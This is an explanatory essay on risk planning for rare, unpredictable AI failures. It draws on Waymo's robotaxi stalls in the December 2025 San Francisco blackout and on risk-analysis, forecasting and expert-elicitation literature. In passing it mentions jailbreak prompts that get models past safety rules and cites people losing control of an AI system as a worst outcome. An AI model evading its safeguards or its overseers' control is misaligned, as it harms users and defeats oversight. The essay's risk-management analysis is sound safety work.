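# Planning for the consequences of rare, unpredictable AI failures

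## What rare, unpredictable AI failures are and how risk teams approach them

Outlier events are AI failures so rare or so new that past data give no usable estimate of how likely they are. Planning for their consequences means asking what harm one would cause and preparing for that harm without waiting for a probability. People can do this for any AI system, including software that checks prescriptions, drives a taxi or trades shares, and frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose systems. The risk team that does this work includes AI specialists, who know how the software works and how it tends to fail, and domain experts, such as pharmacists, grid operators or traders, who know the setting in which people use it.

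A power cut in San Francisco makes a good first case, because both the company and the city put detailed accounts on record.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had hundreds of cars on the streets. Some stopped at the dead lights and failed to cross, while others stopped in the middle of intersections, and drivers had to swerve around them.

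Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post from a few days after the December 20 outage, describes the company's rule for dead traffic lights. Each car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, so it halts and then takes its turn. Sometimes the car also sends a confirmation request to a remote assistance worker and stays where it is until somebody answers. The rule is sensible for a single car, because waiting briefly at one dead light is a small delay that helps it avoid driving into cross traffic. Waymo introduced the confirmation check early on, out of caution, and it had worked in smaller outages. Even on December 20, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

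The rule works much less well when hundreds of cars follow it at once, because they all send their confirmation requests to the same pool of people. Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the two state bodies that license robotaxis, that 829 of its cars spent some time in the blacked-out area between noon and 11 p.m. For the first few hours, the cars had no notable trouble with the signals. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above their usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars sat waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

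A robotaxi waiting at an intersection holds up the traffic behind it, which can include other robotaxis. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that robotaxis were blocking one another, so someone might have to free them in a particular order. That is hard for an operator that handles each car separately.

The number of people answering the requests is less clear. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), which covers a March hearing held by the city's supervisors, gives a figure of 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide, or one for every 43 cars if all 70 were on shift together. Yet SFCTA (2026), the county transportation authority, wrote that Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of operators to cars, among other details, at the same hearing. KQED and the authority both wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which is almost certainly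 a misreading, because Waymo reported 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer by 829 cars. Some of those stops were unrelated to dark signals, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

Averages like these don't show the stops that mattered most. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes some of them, using records from the city's transport, fire, police and emergency departments. A disabled Waymo stopped an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire. A city transit vehicle was delayed 41 minutes. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

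The departments were cautious about assigning blame, because a blackout slows a city down even without robotaxis and dispatch records are not designed to separate the two effects. Still, they counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, against six on the Saturday before. One entry suggests that the backlog does not explain every incident. The first fire crew to reach the burning substation, at 2:20 p.m., found a Waymo in the way more than two hours before the surge in requests.

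Waymo has since added a way to mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests, and an internal alert for jumps in requests about dead signals. At the March hearing, KQED reported, the company said it had improved staffing for big incidents but gave no numbers, and it would not commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" notices into its software. A state law requires that, starting July 1, 2026, first responders be able to reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

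Philip Koopman, who works on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should go further and make a company that handles a blackout badly prove that it can handle an earthquake. That seems fair, since the fixes mostly address the emergency that has already happened. By November 2026 Waymo was at least suspending service sooner. After several cars stalled in heavy rain, the company paused its Bay Area service before the next forecast storms, according to Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). In the blackout, it had taken most of an hour to suspend rides after the requests surged.

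### Hazard, event, failure and consequence

Risk teams need to distinguish between hazards, events, failures and consequences, because each calls for a different fix. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes its definitions from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A hazard is a property, condition or state that can cause harm once something activates it. An event is an occurrence or a change in circumstances. ISO uses "consequence" for any outcome that affects an organisation's objectives, but in planning for AI failures it means only the harm that follows a failure, including knock-on effects. A failure is the point at which the system stops doing what people need from it.

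In San Francisco, the hazard was that hundreds of cars depended on one group of remote workers and would stand still in traffic until they got an answer. This hazard existed every day, mostly unnoticed. The event was the loss of the traffic signals after a fire at a PG&E substation, which Waymo could not have prevented. The main failure came about five hours later, when the remote workers fell behind and the cars stopped moving. One consequence was a late ambulance. Waymo could have reduced the hazard by cutting the number of requests, shortened the failure by pausing service earlier, or limited the consequences by picking up the phone.

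A scenario is a causal account of a failure, from how it begins to the harm it does. It is a planning tool, not a forecast. The harm need not be an injury. In one example from *Risk Assessment*, a set of teaching slides by Haugen and Rausand, nobody is hurt but production stops for 20 days. Haugen and Rausand define the worst-case scenario as the one with the most serious consequence that is physically possible. That is too extreme to be of much use for most planning, so teams work instead with a reasonable worst case, the most severe version they still consider plausible.

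Writing the scenario out also helps a team spot shared causes. The blackout that darkened the signals also cut power at some of Waymo's facilities, so the company began calling cars back to its depots at around 3 p.m. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that cellular networks went down. A common-cause failure is one fault that disables several supposedly independent systems or safeguards at once. A team that plans for the signals, the depots and the phone network as separate problems will miss the shared cause.

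### Risk as three questions

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed a definition of risk that researchers now apply to AI. To ask about a risk, on their view, is to ask three things. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what follows? The answer to the first is a scenario, S; to the second, a likelihood, L; to the third, the consequences, X. Risk is then the set of all these triplets:

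R = {(S₁, L₁, X₁), (S₂, L₂, X₂), …}

Under this definition, risk is a table with one row for each scenario. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) also quotes ISO/IEC Guide 51, a parent document for many product-safety standards, which defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The obvious way to combine them is to multiply, but that loses information. A one-in-ten chance of losing $100 and a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $1,000 both have an expected loss of $10. The table keeps them on separate rows, so a planner can see that the second loss is ten times larger.

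The table also helps with outlier events. If nobody can fill in L, a team can't calculate the product of L and X, but it can still work on S and X. For example, it can estimate how long a car would wait if every signal in a third of the city went dark and requests rose to five times their normal level. The answer depends on how many workers are on shift and how long each request takes, both of which a company can find out. An estimate like this, which assumes that the failure has already occurred, is a conditional estimate.

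Kaplan and Garrick also extended their definition of risk to cover completeness, the problem of scenarios left out because nobody thought of them.

### Frequent errors, grey swans and black swans

Frequent errors produce plenty of data. If robotaxis hesitate at a certain kind of junction every day, the operator can count the cases in its logs and estimate the likelihood of another. Ordinary quality control can handle most such errors.

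Some writers call a rare but foreseen failure a grey swan. It has a row in the table, but there is too little history to give it a trustworthy number. An example would be a fleet that freezes during a major earthquake. A failure that nobody has listed in the table is a black swan, a term from the essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb, if it also has an extreme impact and seems explainable only afterwards.

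Rarity alone doesn't make a failure worth this much effort. The textbook section *Tail Events and Black Swans* compares shark attacks with forest fires. A shark can't usually attack many people at once, so even the deadliest attack is a small part of the total, and the size of the next one is fairly predictable. Fire spreads from tree to tree, so a few huge fires may account for most of the forest ever burnt, and a guess about the size of the next one could be wrong by orders of magnitude. A faulty sensor on one robotaxi is like a shark attack, but 800 robotaxis that share one queue for help are more like a forest, because trouble with some of them can spread to the rest through the queue.

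Many of these failures involve deep uncertainty, which means that people do not know, or cannot agree on, the possible outcomes or their probabilities. Hydrologists can estimate a hundred-year flood from a shorter record by fitting a curve to past floods and extending it, and this works tolerably if the river keeps behaving as it did. AI systems rarely stay the same for long enough to do this, because developers update the software, fleets grow, and customers put the same model to new uses. Ziosi and colleagues also point to weak records. Many incident databases rely on voluntary reports, so they may over-represent incidents that drew public attention, and many of the controls for frontier models are too new to have a track record. Two competent experts can therefore give very different probabilities, with no data to settle the disagreement.

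Whether a failure is unpredictable also depends on who is trying to predict it. Waymo called the circumstances of the power cut a novel challenge for its fleet. The San Francisco departments disagreed, replying that everyone knows widespread outages and earthquakes will happen. They also cited June 8, 2025, six months before the blackout, when dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone, but got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message. The dispatchers therefore already knew that the hotline could fail in an emergency, while Waymo knew how its cars requested help. Someone would have needed both pieces of knowledge to predict that a large blackout would overwhelm the remote workers and then jam the hotline as well. The city has the stronger argument about the blackout itself, which was a grey swan, but it may well be that nobody had anticipated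 the particular way it jammed the fleet.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) make a similar point mathematically in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*. They argue that some black swans arise in a world that stays the same, when people take a possible event to be impossible and overestimate what they stand to gain. The usual view is that black swans come from changes in the world. In their model, this distorted perception doesn't harm a one-step decision, because the options keep the same ranking, but it can lead people to the wrong plan with as few as three possible states and two steps. Their real-world example is Lehman Brothers, the bank that went bankrupt within 72 hours in 2008. They say that only investors' perception changed in that time. That is a contestable reading of a bank run, and the proofs don't show how often such mistakes occur. But the hypothesis does fit San Francisco, where the hazard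 had been visible for some time.

### The steps of the method

Standard risk management, in the outline that Ziosi and colleagues give, goes from planning to identifying risks, analysing them, judging whether they are acceptable and reducing them. The analysis stage calls for a likelihood as well as a severity. Planning for consequences keeps much of this order but leaves the likelihood blank where nobody can defend a figure, on the grounds that an invented one may mislead. The work then goes as follows:

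1. Assemble a team of AI specialists and domain experts, and use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining and combining their judgements.
2. Find the failures worth planning for, including ones with no precedent, with the help of hazard-analysis techniques from older industries.
3. Trace each failure to its consequences, through the people and services that depend on the system, and make conditional estimates of the harm.
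4. Choose a strategy that holds up acceptably across many scenarios, since there are no reliable probabilities with which to pick the best one.
5. Build safeguards into the system, among them a fallback, which is the reduced or manual way of working for times when people cannot trust the AI.
6. Rehearse the response with everyone who would have to carry it out, and agree beforehand on the triggers, the conditions that start it.
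7. Check the work against exercises, outside review and real incidents, and correct the plan where it turns out to be wrong.

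## Why plan for consequences rather than probabilities

Leaving the likelihood blank breaks with standard practice. Risk analysts usually multiply how often each bad event happens by the harm it does, and then add up the results. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, write the sum as

R = Σ fᵢcᵢ

where fᵢ is the number of times a year that event i happens, cᵢ is the harm it does each time, and R is the total risk per year. To use the formula, an analyst needs a complete list of events and a usable f for each one.

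An imaginary hospital uses software to check prescriptions. Bursts of false alarms happen 50 times a year and cost $2,000 each, and the software goes down twice a year at $40,000 a time, for a total of $180,000 a year. The hospital also worries that an update could make the software approve wrong doses for hundreds of patients before anyone notices, at a cost of $20 million. This has never happened, and its probability is the one figure the hospital has no good data on. If the chance is one in a thousand per year, the expected annual cost of all three failures is $200,000, but if it is one in ten, the expected cost is nearly $2.2 million.

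Events missing from the list are a bigger problem, because they add nothing to R and nothing in the total shows that they were left out. Gutfraind and Bier accept that the sum is useful when people know which outcomes they fear and mainly need to estimate the odds. They think it is impractical for systems built on large language models (LLMs), which are new, complex, and exposed to attackers who adapt.

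### What a clean test record can prove

One might hope to find f by testing. That works for frequent errors, but the arithmetic for rare ones is discouraging.

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each use, and that one use has no influence on the next. The chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance at 5%:

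(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

When no harm has occurred in n cases, dividing 3 by n gives the approximate upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the risk. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had handled more than 30 cases without a disastrous complication. In the example in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, none of 100 patients was harmed, but the true risk could still be as high as 3%.

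Developers can run far more tests than a surgeon has patients, but their systems also get far more use. After 10,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000. At a million uses a day, that would be 300 failures a day. To rule out more than one failure a day with the same confidence, the developer would need 3 million clean tests. To rule out more than one a year, the developer would need about 1.1 billion.

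This is an upper limit, and the true rate may be much lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using whatever else people know, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". That is good advice for an operation that resembles a thousand others. In Bayesian statistics, an analyst starts with a prior, a probability based on earlier knowledge, and updates it with the test results. For an outlier event, though, the estimate depends almost entirely on the prior. One expert might start with no view, treating every failure rate as equally likely, while another starts at one in a million and holds that view as firmly as if a million past uses supported it. After the same 10,000 clean tests, the first expert's estimate is about one in 10,000 and the second's is still about one in a million, 100 times lower.

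The 3/n limit also depends on the tests being independent and resembling later use, and neither is a safe assumption for AI. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet and colleagues at SaferAI give the example of a phishing detector. Attackers use what they learned from their first 100 failures to design attempt 101, so a long run of blocked attacks doesn't guarantee that the next one will be blocked. In *AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective*, Jin and Lee (2025) make the broader criticism that developers tend to check robustness once, before release, against a fixed set of threats, even though conditions change afterwards. New jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety rules) often appear within days of a fix.

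The 3/n limit can also fail when many systems operate together. Even if one robotaxi crossed 10,000 dark junctions without a stall, the limit would not be a useful guide to the risk of stalls among the 800 or so robotaxis that shared one pool of remote workers in San Francisco.

Even a correct answer to a single question is weak evidence that a model will keep getting it right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The study also grouped the questions into families of four close variants and checked whether a model stayed right across repeated runs and variants. On that measure, the top five averaged 85.8%. Part of the drop is expected, because a model that is right 97%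 of the time on independent tries gets four in a row right only about 89% of the time.

Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these error rates don't apply to ordinary use. Errors this common also aren't outliers. But a developer who runs each test once and counts each pass as a task the model can do will miss failures that appear when customers ask the same thing a thousand times.

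### Why forecasters can't fill the gap

Forecasters might be able to supply f if tests cannot. Goodwin and Wright (2010) reviewed eight forecasting methods in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* to see which give well-calibrated probabilities. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 10% of the days for which the forecast was 10%.

Rarity by itself does not rule this out. Nobody could predict the winning numbers in the UK national lottery, but anyone could work out that a given set had one chance in 13,983,816. The trouble starts when no such calculation is possible, and Goodwin and Wright give six causes:

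- **Sparse reference class.** There are too few similar past cases to count.
- **Outdated or incomplete reference class.** The past cases come from a world that has since changed, or they include no extreme ones.
- **Wrong statistical model.** Financial models often assume that price changes follow a normal distribution. On that assumption, the 1987 stock market crash should happen once in several billion lifetimes of the universe.
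- **Misplaced causality.** Two things moved together in the past and analysts wrongly conclude that one drives the other.
- **Cognitive biases.** If each of 100 parts has a 90% chance of working, people tend to guess far too high for the whole machine. When the parts fail independently, the chance that all 100 work is about one in 38,000.
- **Frame blindness.** People look at a problem from one habitual angle and so forecast the wrong thing.

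Frame blindness is probably the most relevant to San Francisco. A team that thought of dark traffic lights as a driving problem could have estimated the chance of a collision at each junction quite well without ever considering the queue for remote help.

Goodwin and Wright found weaknesses in all eight methods:

| Method | Where it helps | Where it falls short on rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical forecasting | Large sets of past cases | Unreliable when cases are few or out of date |
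| Expert judgement | Few past cases | No feedback to learn from, and some experts defend a pet theory |
| Decomposition into smaller steps | Steps that are common enough to have data | The choice of steps reflects existing assumptions about causes |
| Structured analogies | Making the most of a few similar cases | Draws attention away from events with no precedent |
| Statistics adjusted by judgement | Known special events, such as a tax change | People adjust too often, and misjudge by how much |
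| Delphi, in which experts revise their estimates anonymously over several rounds | Exchanging reasons can expose biases | Most panels exchange only numbers |
| Prediction markets | Fast response to news | Somebody must think of the event before anyone can bet on it |
| Scenario planning | Tracing causes beyond past cases | Participants may repeat current worries, or trust a story because it is detailed |

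Most teams fall back on expert judgement to estimate the probability of a rare failure. Weather forecasters do well partly because they make many forecasts and soon find out whether they were right. A life insurance underwriter may wait 20 years to learn that an applicant was a bad risk. Nobody gets feedback on estimates for an event that has never happened, so there is little reason to expect experience to improve them.

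This was a review of existing studies and did not test the methods against each other. It also predates the AI systems on which forecasters have since built a track record, but the reasoning about feedback still holds.

Scenario planning is the only one of the eight methods that does not try to produce a probability or a point forecast. A team using it does not have to invent a number, but it can still leave events off its list. Goodwin and Wright describe an exercise with the mortgage business of a large European bank, held a few months before the American subprime crisis. The directors showed no awareness of the factors that were about to cause the crisis, and the bank was thinking of lending more to subprime borrowers.

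### Taleb's argument

In *The Black Swan* (2007), Taleb wrote that he did not know the odds of an earthquake but could imagine how one would affect San Francisco. People can know the consequences of such an event but not its probability, so they should base their decisions on the consequences.

Taleb made a version of this argument to the US Congress in 2011, while opposing plans for a federal office to measure risk across the financial system. His testimony, *Report on the Effectiveness and Possible Side Effects*, includes a technical paper that sets out the reasoning. Rarer events have fewer past cases, so estimates of their probability have larger errors. They also tend to do more harm. In the sum R = Σ fᵢcᵢ, the worst estimates of probability (f) are therefore multiplied by the largest harms (c).

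Extending a curve beyond the data, as hydrologists do with floods, does not remove the problem. For quantities that can take extreme values, Taleb uses

P(X > x) = Kx^(−α)

which gives the probability that a loss X will be larger than some amount x. K is a constant, and α, the tail exponent, sets how quickly large losses become less likely. If α is 2, a loss ten times larger is 100 times less likely. If α is 3, it is 1,000 times less likely. For a loss 100 times larger, the two answers already differ by a factor of 100. Taleb calculated α more than 40,000 times from different samples of economic data and found an average error of more than 1, so the data often cannot tell a 2 from a 3.

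Taleb considers forecasting safe enough when extremes are mild, or when a decision depends only on whether something happens and not on how large it is. Forecasting is dangerous in what he calls the fourth quadrant, where extremes can be huge and their size matters. Forest fires belong there, and so may failures of a robotaxi fleet or of a model that thousands of companies rely on.

Taleb also thinks that a bad number is worse than none, because people rely on it even when they know it is worthless. In one experiment he cites, German judges rolled dice before deciding on a sentence, and those who rolled high gave sentences about 50% longer. In another, people who saw a complicated formula took more risk than people who saw a simple one with the same answer. These results are a good reason to distrust an invented f, but they are weaker evidence for having no number at all, since a manager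 without an official estimate will probably still act on a private hunch that nobody can check.

### Probability neglect and unlimited spending

People who focus on how bad an outcome would be often overlook how unlikely it is, a tendency the legal scholar Cass Sunstein named probability neglect. Planning for consequences can look like a deliberate form of the same mistake. If likelihood does not count, every imaginable disaster is a reason to spend money, and there is no obvious point at which to stop.

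Some crisis researchers advise organisations to prepare for many kinds of crises, including improbable ones, but Goodwin and Wright found nothing in the literature on whether the benefits justify the cost, or on how managers should rank one crisis against another. Gutfraind and Bier point out that more safeguards do not always make a system safer, because overlapping safeguards add complexity and can cause new failures, as they did in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

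Teams can limit the spending in several ways. They can drop scenarios that nobody can explain. Goodwin and Wright count a scenario as plausible only if someone can describe the events that would lead to it, which excludes, for example, economic growth of 3,000%. Teams can also favour measures that work for many scenarios. A pharmacy that can check prescriptions by hand for a day is better prepared for a bad update, a power cut or a cyberattack, and it pays for that ability only once. Finally, teams can match the effort to the stakes. Gutfraind and Bier suggest cheap, general precautions for a simple internal reporting tool and reserve more demanding ones for complex or valuable systems.

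It also helps to ask how likely a failure would have to be for a safeguard to pay for itself. A safeguard that costs $50,000 a year and would prevent a $20 million loss breaks even when the chance of that loss is one in 400 per year. Two experts who cannot agree on the probability may still agree that it is higher than that. This method uses likelihood only as a threshold, and the fuller decision rules take a similar approach.

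The objection still partly holds for the very worst outcomes. When the possible harm runs to trillions of dollars or millions of lives, the break-even probability becomes so small that almost any expense seems justified. The team is then arguing again about tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate.

### When nobody knows the consequences either

Taleb's argument assumes that consequences are easier to know than probabilities, which may not be true for a truly new failure. The best evidence comes from Taleb's own paper. The investment bank Morgan Stanley predicted a credit crisis but was still badly hurt because it did not foresee how large the crisis would be.

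In Taleb's data on 43 economic variables, knowing that a move will be extreme is little help in estimating its size. Among upward moves more than 5 times the average size, the mean was 6.5 times the average. Among those more than 10 times the average, it was about 14, and among those more than 20 times, about 36, although only six moves were that large. Under a normal distribution, the mean would be only slightly above each cut-off. Taleb concludes that crises have no typical size, so testing a bank against one imagined crisis gives false comfort. Planning around a reasonable worst case has the same problem.

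Taleb recommends limiting exposure. An investor who keeps most of a portfolio in government bonds knows roughly the most that the rest can lose, whatever the market does. Similarly, a bank can cap the total value of the trades that an AI algorithm makes in a day, and a taxi company can cap the number of driverless cars in one district. These caps put a rough upper limit on the harm, so the team doesn't have to predict the size of a failure. The cap has to apply to the total because, as Taleb notes, an insurer can cap every single claim and still face a ruinous loss if enough claims arrive together. Much the same thing happened when hundreds of driverless cars, each operating cautiously, stopped on the same evening.

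Consequences also depend heavily on the setting, which people often know well even when the failure is new. A pharmacist can describe what happens on a ward when nobody can trust the prescription software, and most of that description stays the same whether the cause is a bad update or something nobody has thought of. This is the strongest reason to think Taleb is right about most AI in ordinary use.

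The argument is much weaker for frontier models. Many people use them in different settings and for different purposes, so it may be hard to cap the harm they could cause. Touzet and colleagues add that nobody can directly test some of the worst outcomes, such as people losing control of an AI system. In those cases, the consequences may be nearly as uncertain as the odds, so estimates of either deserve the same suspicion.

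### Trade-offs without estimates

Touzet and colleagues object that scenarios without estimates cannot support real trade-offs. They want risk modelling to combine building scenarios with estimating the likelihood and harm of each. Estimates let a decision-maker rank scenarios, compare a system's risks with its benefits, and see which step in a chain of events most needs a safeguard. Analysts can also state their confidence in an estimate and correct it when new data arrive.

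Ignoring probabilities entirely is a serious problem when planners must choose between protections. Suppose a hospital can afford either a backup for its prescription software or a second reader for its AI-assisted scans. If one failure is a hundred times more likely than the other, knowing how bad each would be is not enough to decide which protection to buy.

But risk can be estimated at different levels of detail. Touzet and colleagues themselves reproduce risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell's scale, which runs from level 0 to level 5. At the lowest levels, analysts only identify the hazard, then the worst case, then a plausible upper limit on the harm. They don't produce full probability curves until level 4. A team can do the early levels well and stop when it lacks the evidence to go further. Touzet and colleagues also warn against trusting figures just because they look precise.

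Their survey of five industries supports a mixture of the two approaches. In each industry, they found some methods that set likelihood aside and others that estimate it:

| Industry | Methods that set likelihood aside | Methods that estimate likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Reactors must withstand a set list of accidents, such as a major coolant leak, even if a safety system fails too | Analysts model thousands of accident sequences |
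| Aviation | An aircraft must still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off | Safety managers rate hazards by likelihood and severity |
| Cybersecurity | Analysts score how severe a software flaw is, largely leaving aside the chance of an attack | Simulations estimate yearly losses in money |
| Finance | Regulators test banks against set, severe downturns | Banks estimate how likely they are to lose more than a given sum |
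| Submarines | The US Navy demands verifiable evidence that hulls stay watertight and that boats can recover from flooding | Analysts use probabilities for some new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries |

Cybersecurity fits the pattern loosely, because a severity score is not a safety requirement. The most striking case is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which does not accept probabilistic assessments as grounds for certification because nobody can verify them. The reasoning behind planning for consequences is very similar.

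The history of nuclear power supports planning for probabilities instead. American analysts published the first large probabilistic study of reactors in 1975. Four years later, the accident at Three Mile Island combined equipment failures with human errors in a way that was hard to predict from fixed lists of accidents, and probabilistic methods were better suited to it. Aviation regulators also moved towards probabilities after they found that complying with design rules did not prevent accidents with complex organisational causes. A team that works only from a short list of severe scenarios could repeat these industries' mistakes.

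Touzet and colleagues want AI developers to use both approaches, with fixed requirements for the gravest risks. They even argue that the probability of some outcomes must be zero, which other industries cannot show for their own risks. For example, an aircraft that can climb on one engine might not survive every engine failure.

The larger difficulty is that nobody has laws for the inside of a large AI model equivalent to the physical laws engineers use to work out whether a hull will hold at a given depth. Nobody can list every possible accident for a system that people use for almost anything, either. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI that developers can prove is safe.

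Organisations that use AI can set some fixed requirements of their own before that research is done. A hospital can require its staff to be able to dispense medicines safely for a day without the software, and a city can require that driverless cars clear a junction when remote workers stop answering. Both can test whether these requirements are met without knowing why or how often the AI might fail.

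## Choosing the experts and drawing out their judgement

A hospital's prescription software might show doctors a list of warnings about each order. When the software loses contact with its drug database, the list comes up empty. An AI specialist would know this, and might consider it harmless because the software keeps running. A pharmacist would know that doctors read an empty list as a sign that the order is safe, and that the pharmacy stopped double-checking those orders by hand last year. But the pharmacist has no reason to suspect that a lost connection can also empty the list. Neither alone would realise that hundreds of orders could go unchecked without anyone noticing.

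### Who should be on the team

Besides AI specialists and domain experts, the team needs people who operate the system every day, because they know workarounds that aren't in the manual. A night nurse may know that staff on a busy ward click through warnings in batches. Someone should also speak for the people who could be harmed. A patient who takes medicine at home may be the only person who could notice a wrong dose. San Francisco's dispatchers, who already knew that Waymo's hotline could fail, would have been an obvious choice for a team planning for a blackout.

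Banks and insurers already employ people to check the models they use, which gives them a head start. For *Approaching Emergent Risks*, McGee (2024) interviewed nine practitioners in UK finance and reviewed research on how financial firms manage AI. Scholars disagree about how much existing arrangements need to change. Some want firms to hire risk staff who specialise in AI. Others stress that AI behaves so differently across settings that firms should consult the people it affects.

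There is some evidence that users help to find AI failures. *fAIlureNotes* (2023) looked at how designers anticipate the failures of AI products, and most of their methods did not involve the AI model. Designers used their imagination, acted out scenes, or had a person pretend to be the AI. One read science fiction for ideas. Only three participants described ways of finding errors before release that involved both real models and real users. The study concluded that comparing users' expectations with the model's behaviour was an effective way to find failures early.

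Users tend to notice only some kinds of failure, though. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, April 2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States about a fictional chatbot called Waso. The researchers wrote 24 scenarios illustrating 12 kinds of failure, drawing on publicly reported incidents, and assigned participants to scenarios at random. In one, somebody cooking for a friend with a nut allergy asks for a nut-free recipe and gets one containing nuts. In another, a user looks up places to visit and gets a real person's name and contact details.

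Participants were widely aware of failures they could see in the chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures that began with the developer's earlier choices, such as how it collected and used data. This supports a mixed team, since a nurse can report that an answer looks wrong but may not think to ask about the data behind it. However, the participants were members of the public imagining an everyday chatbot, and trained staff may notice more in a tool they use all day.

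Specialists don't always agree on what kind of failure has occurred. Li and colleagues had eight experts in responsible AI judge which kind of failure each of 24 scenarios showed. Afterwards, the researchers moved two scenarios to a different category and listed other plausible categories for four more.

### A session from start to finish

A facilitator with no stake in the system should run the session. The AI specialists first write a short description of the system in plain language. It covers the system's inputs and outputs, what the software can do without a person's approval, what it depends on, and how it behaves when something it depends on is missing. Everyone else reads the description and asks questions. In the imaginary hospital, this might be enough to expose the problem, since a pharmacist would probably ask how a doctor can tell a failed check from one that found no problems.

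Next, everyone answers the same questions alone and in writing, before any discussion. Once a senior doctor has said that staff would notice the fault within an hour, a junior nurse will find it awkward to say three days.

The facilitator then shows the group all the answers and the reasons for them, without names. The group should discuss why the answers differ, but it doesn't have to reach agreement. A pharmacist who wrote "four hours" may have pictured a Tuesday morning, while a nurse who wrote "60 hours" pictured a holiday weekend. Both may be right, in which case the team has found two scenarios. Afterwards, everyone revises their answers in private so that nobody has to back down in front of colleagues.

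Finally, the facilitator records the revised answers, the reasons for them, and any remaining disagreements, along with the evidence that would settle them. A lone objection is worth keeping because the person who raised it may be the only one who knows that part of the system.

Written records have drawbacks. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) describe using premortems inside the US government. In these exercises, a team imagines that its plan has failed. They held them in a trusted group with no written record, partly because a leak to the press or Congress could undermine support for the strategy. A company's lawyers may have similar worries. One compromise is to record the objection but not who made it, which keeps most of the record's value.

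### Questions about consequences

The table applies five questions about consequences to the empty warning list.

| Question | Who is likely to know | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who would it harm? | Pharmacists and patients | People whose medicines interact, including some who have already gone home |
| How fast? | Doctors and pharmacists | Within hours for some overdoses, and over weeks for slow kidney damage |
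| How would anyone notice? | Nurses and AI specialists | Perhaps only when a patient fell ill, because the screen would look normal |
| Could anyone undo it? | Doctors and software staff | Often, if the hospital could list the affected orders and reach the patients |
| How much harm would it do? | Everyone, each for a different part | A low, a central and a high value |

Teams working on frontier models need a wider set of prompts. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, wrote one to supplement the voluntary AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It lists types of harm to consider, including damage to critical infrastructure and democratic institutions, and gives a scale for rating their size. They also point out that harms to individuals can become a large-scale risk if they accumulate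 or affect many people at once, which a team would miss if it asked only about the typical user.

For the last question in the table, people need to agree on what "low" and "high" mean. A common choice is for the expert to give a low value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. For the central value, they give a number that they think the truth is equally likely to fall above or below.

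Different people can then supply different parts of the estimate. Suppose the AI specialists expect the software to let through one dangerous order an hour while the database is unavailable. The pharmacist gives low, central and high estimates of 4, 12 and 60 hours for how long staff would take to notice. The conditional estimates are therefore 4, 12 and 60 dangerous orders. If the hourly rate is uncertain too, multiplying the two high values gives a more extreme result than either expert had in mind. If the two quantities are unrelated, both would exceed their high values only about one time in 400. The result may still be a reasonable worst case, but the team should recognise that it is using a worst case.

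### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's weighting

Several established protocols standardize these steps. In a Delphi study, experts see a summary of the group's anonymous answers before each new round. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed ten techniques from other industries for companies that aim to build AI as capable as people at most mental tasks. They strongly recommended three of them. Delphi was one, because it combines many viewpoints and lets people take part remotely and anonymously. They were mostly thinking of forecasts of likelihood, but the same procedure works for conditional estimates.

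The IDEA protocol, which grew out of conservation science, is named for its four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Experts research the question and answer it privately, discuss their differences, then answer privately again. The facilitator combines the second set of answers, usually as a simple average. Experts normally give their low and high values before their best guess, so that the best guess doesn't narrow the range.

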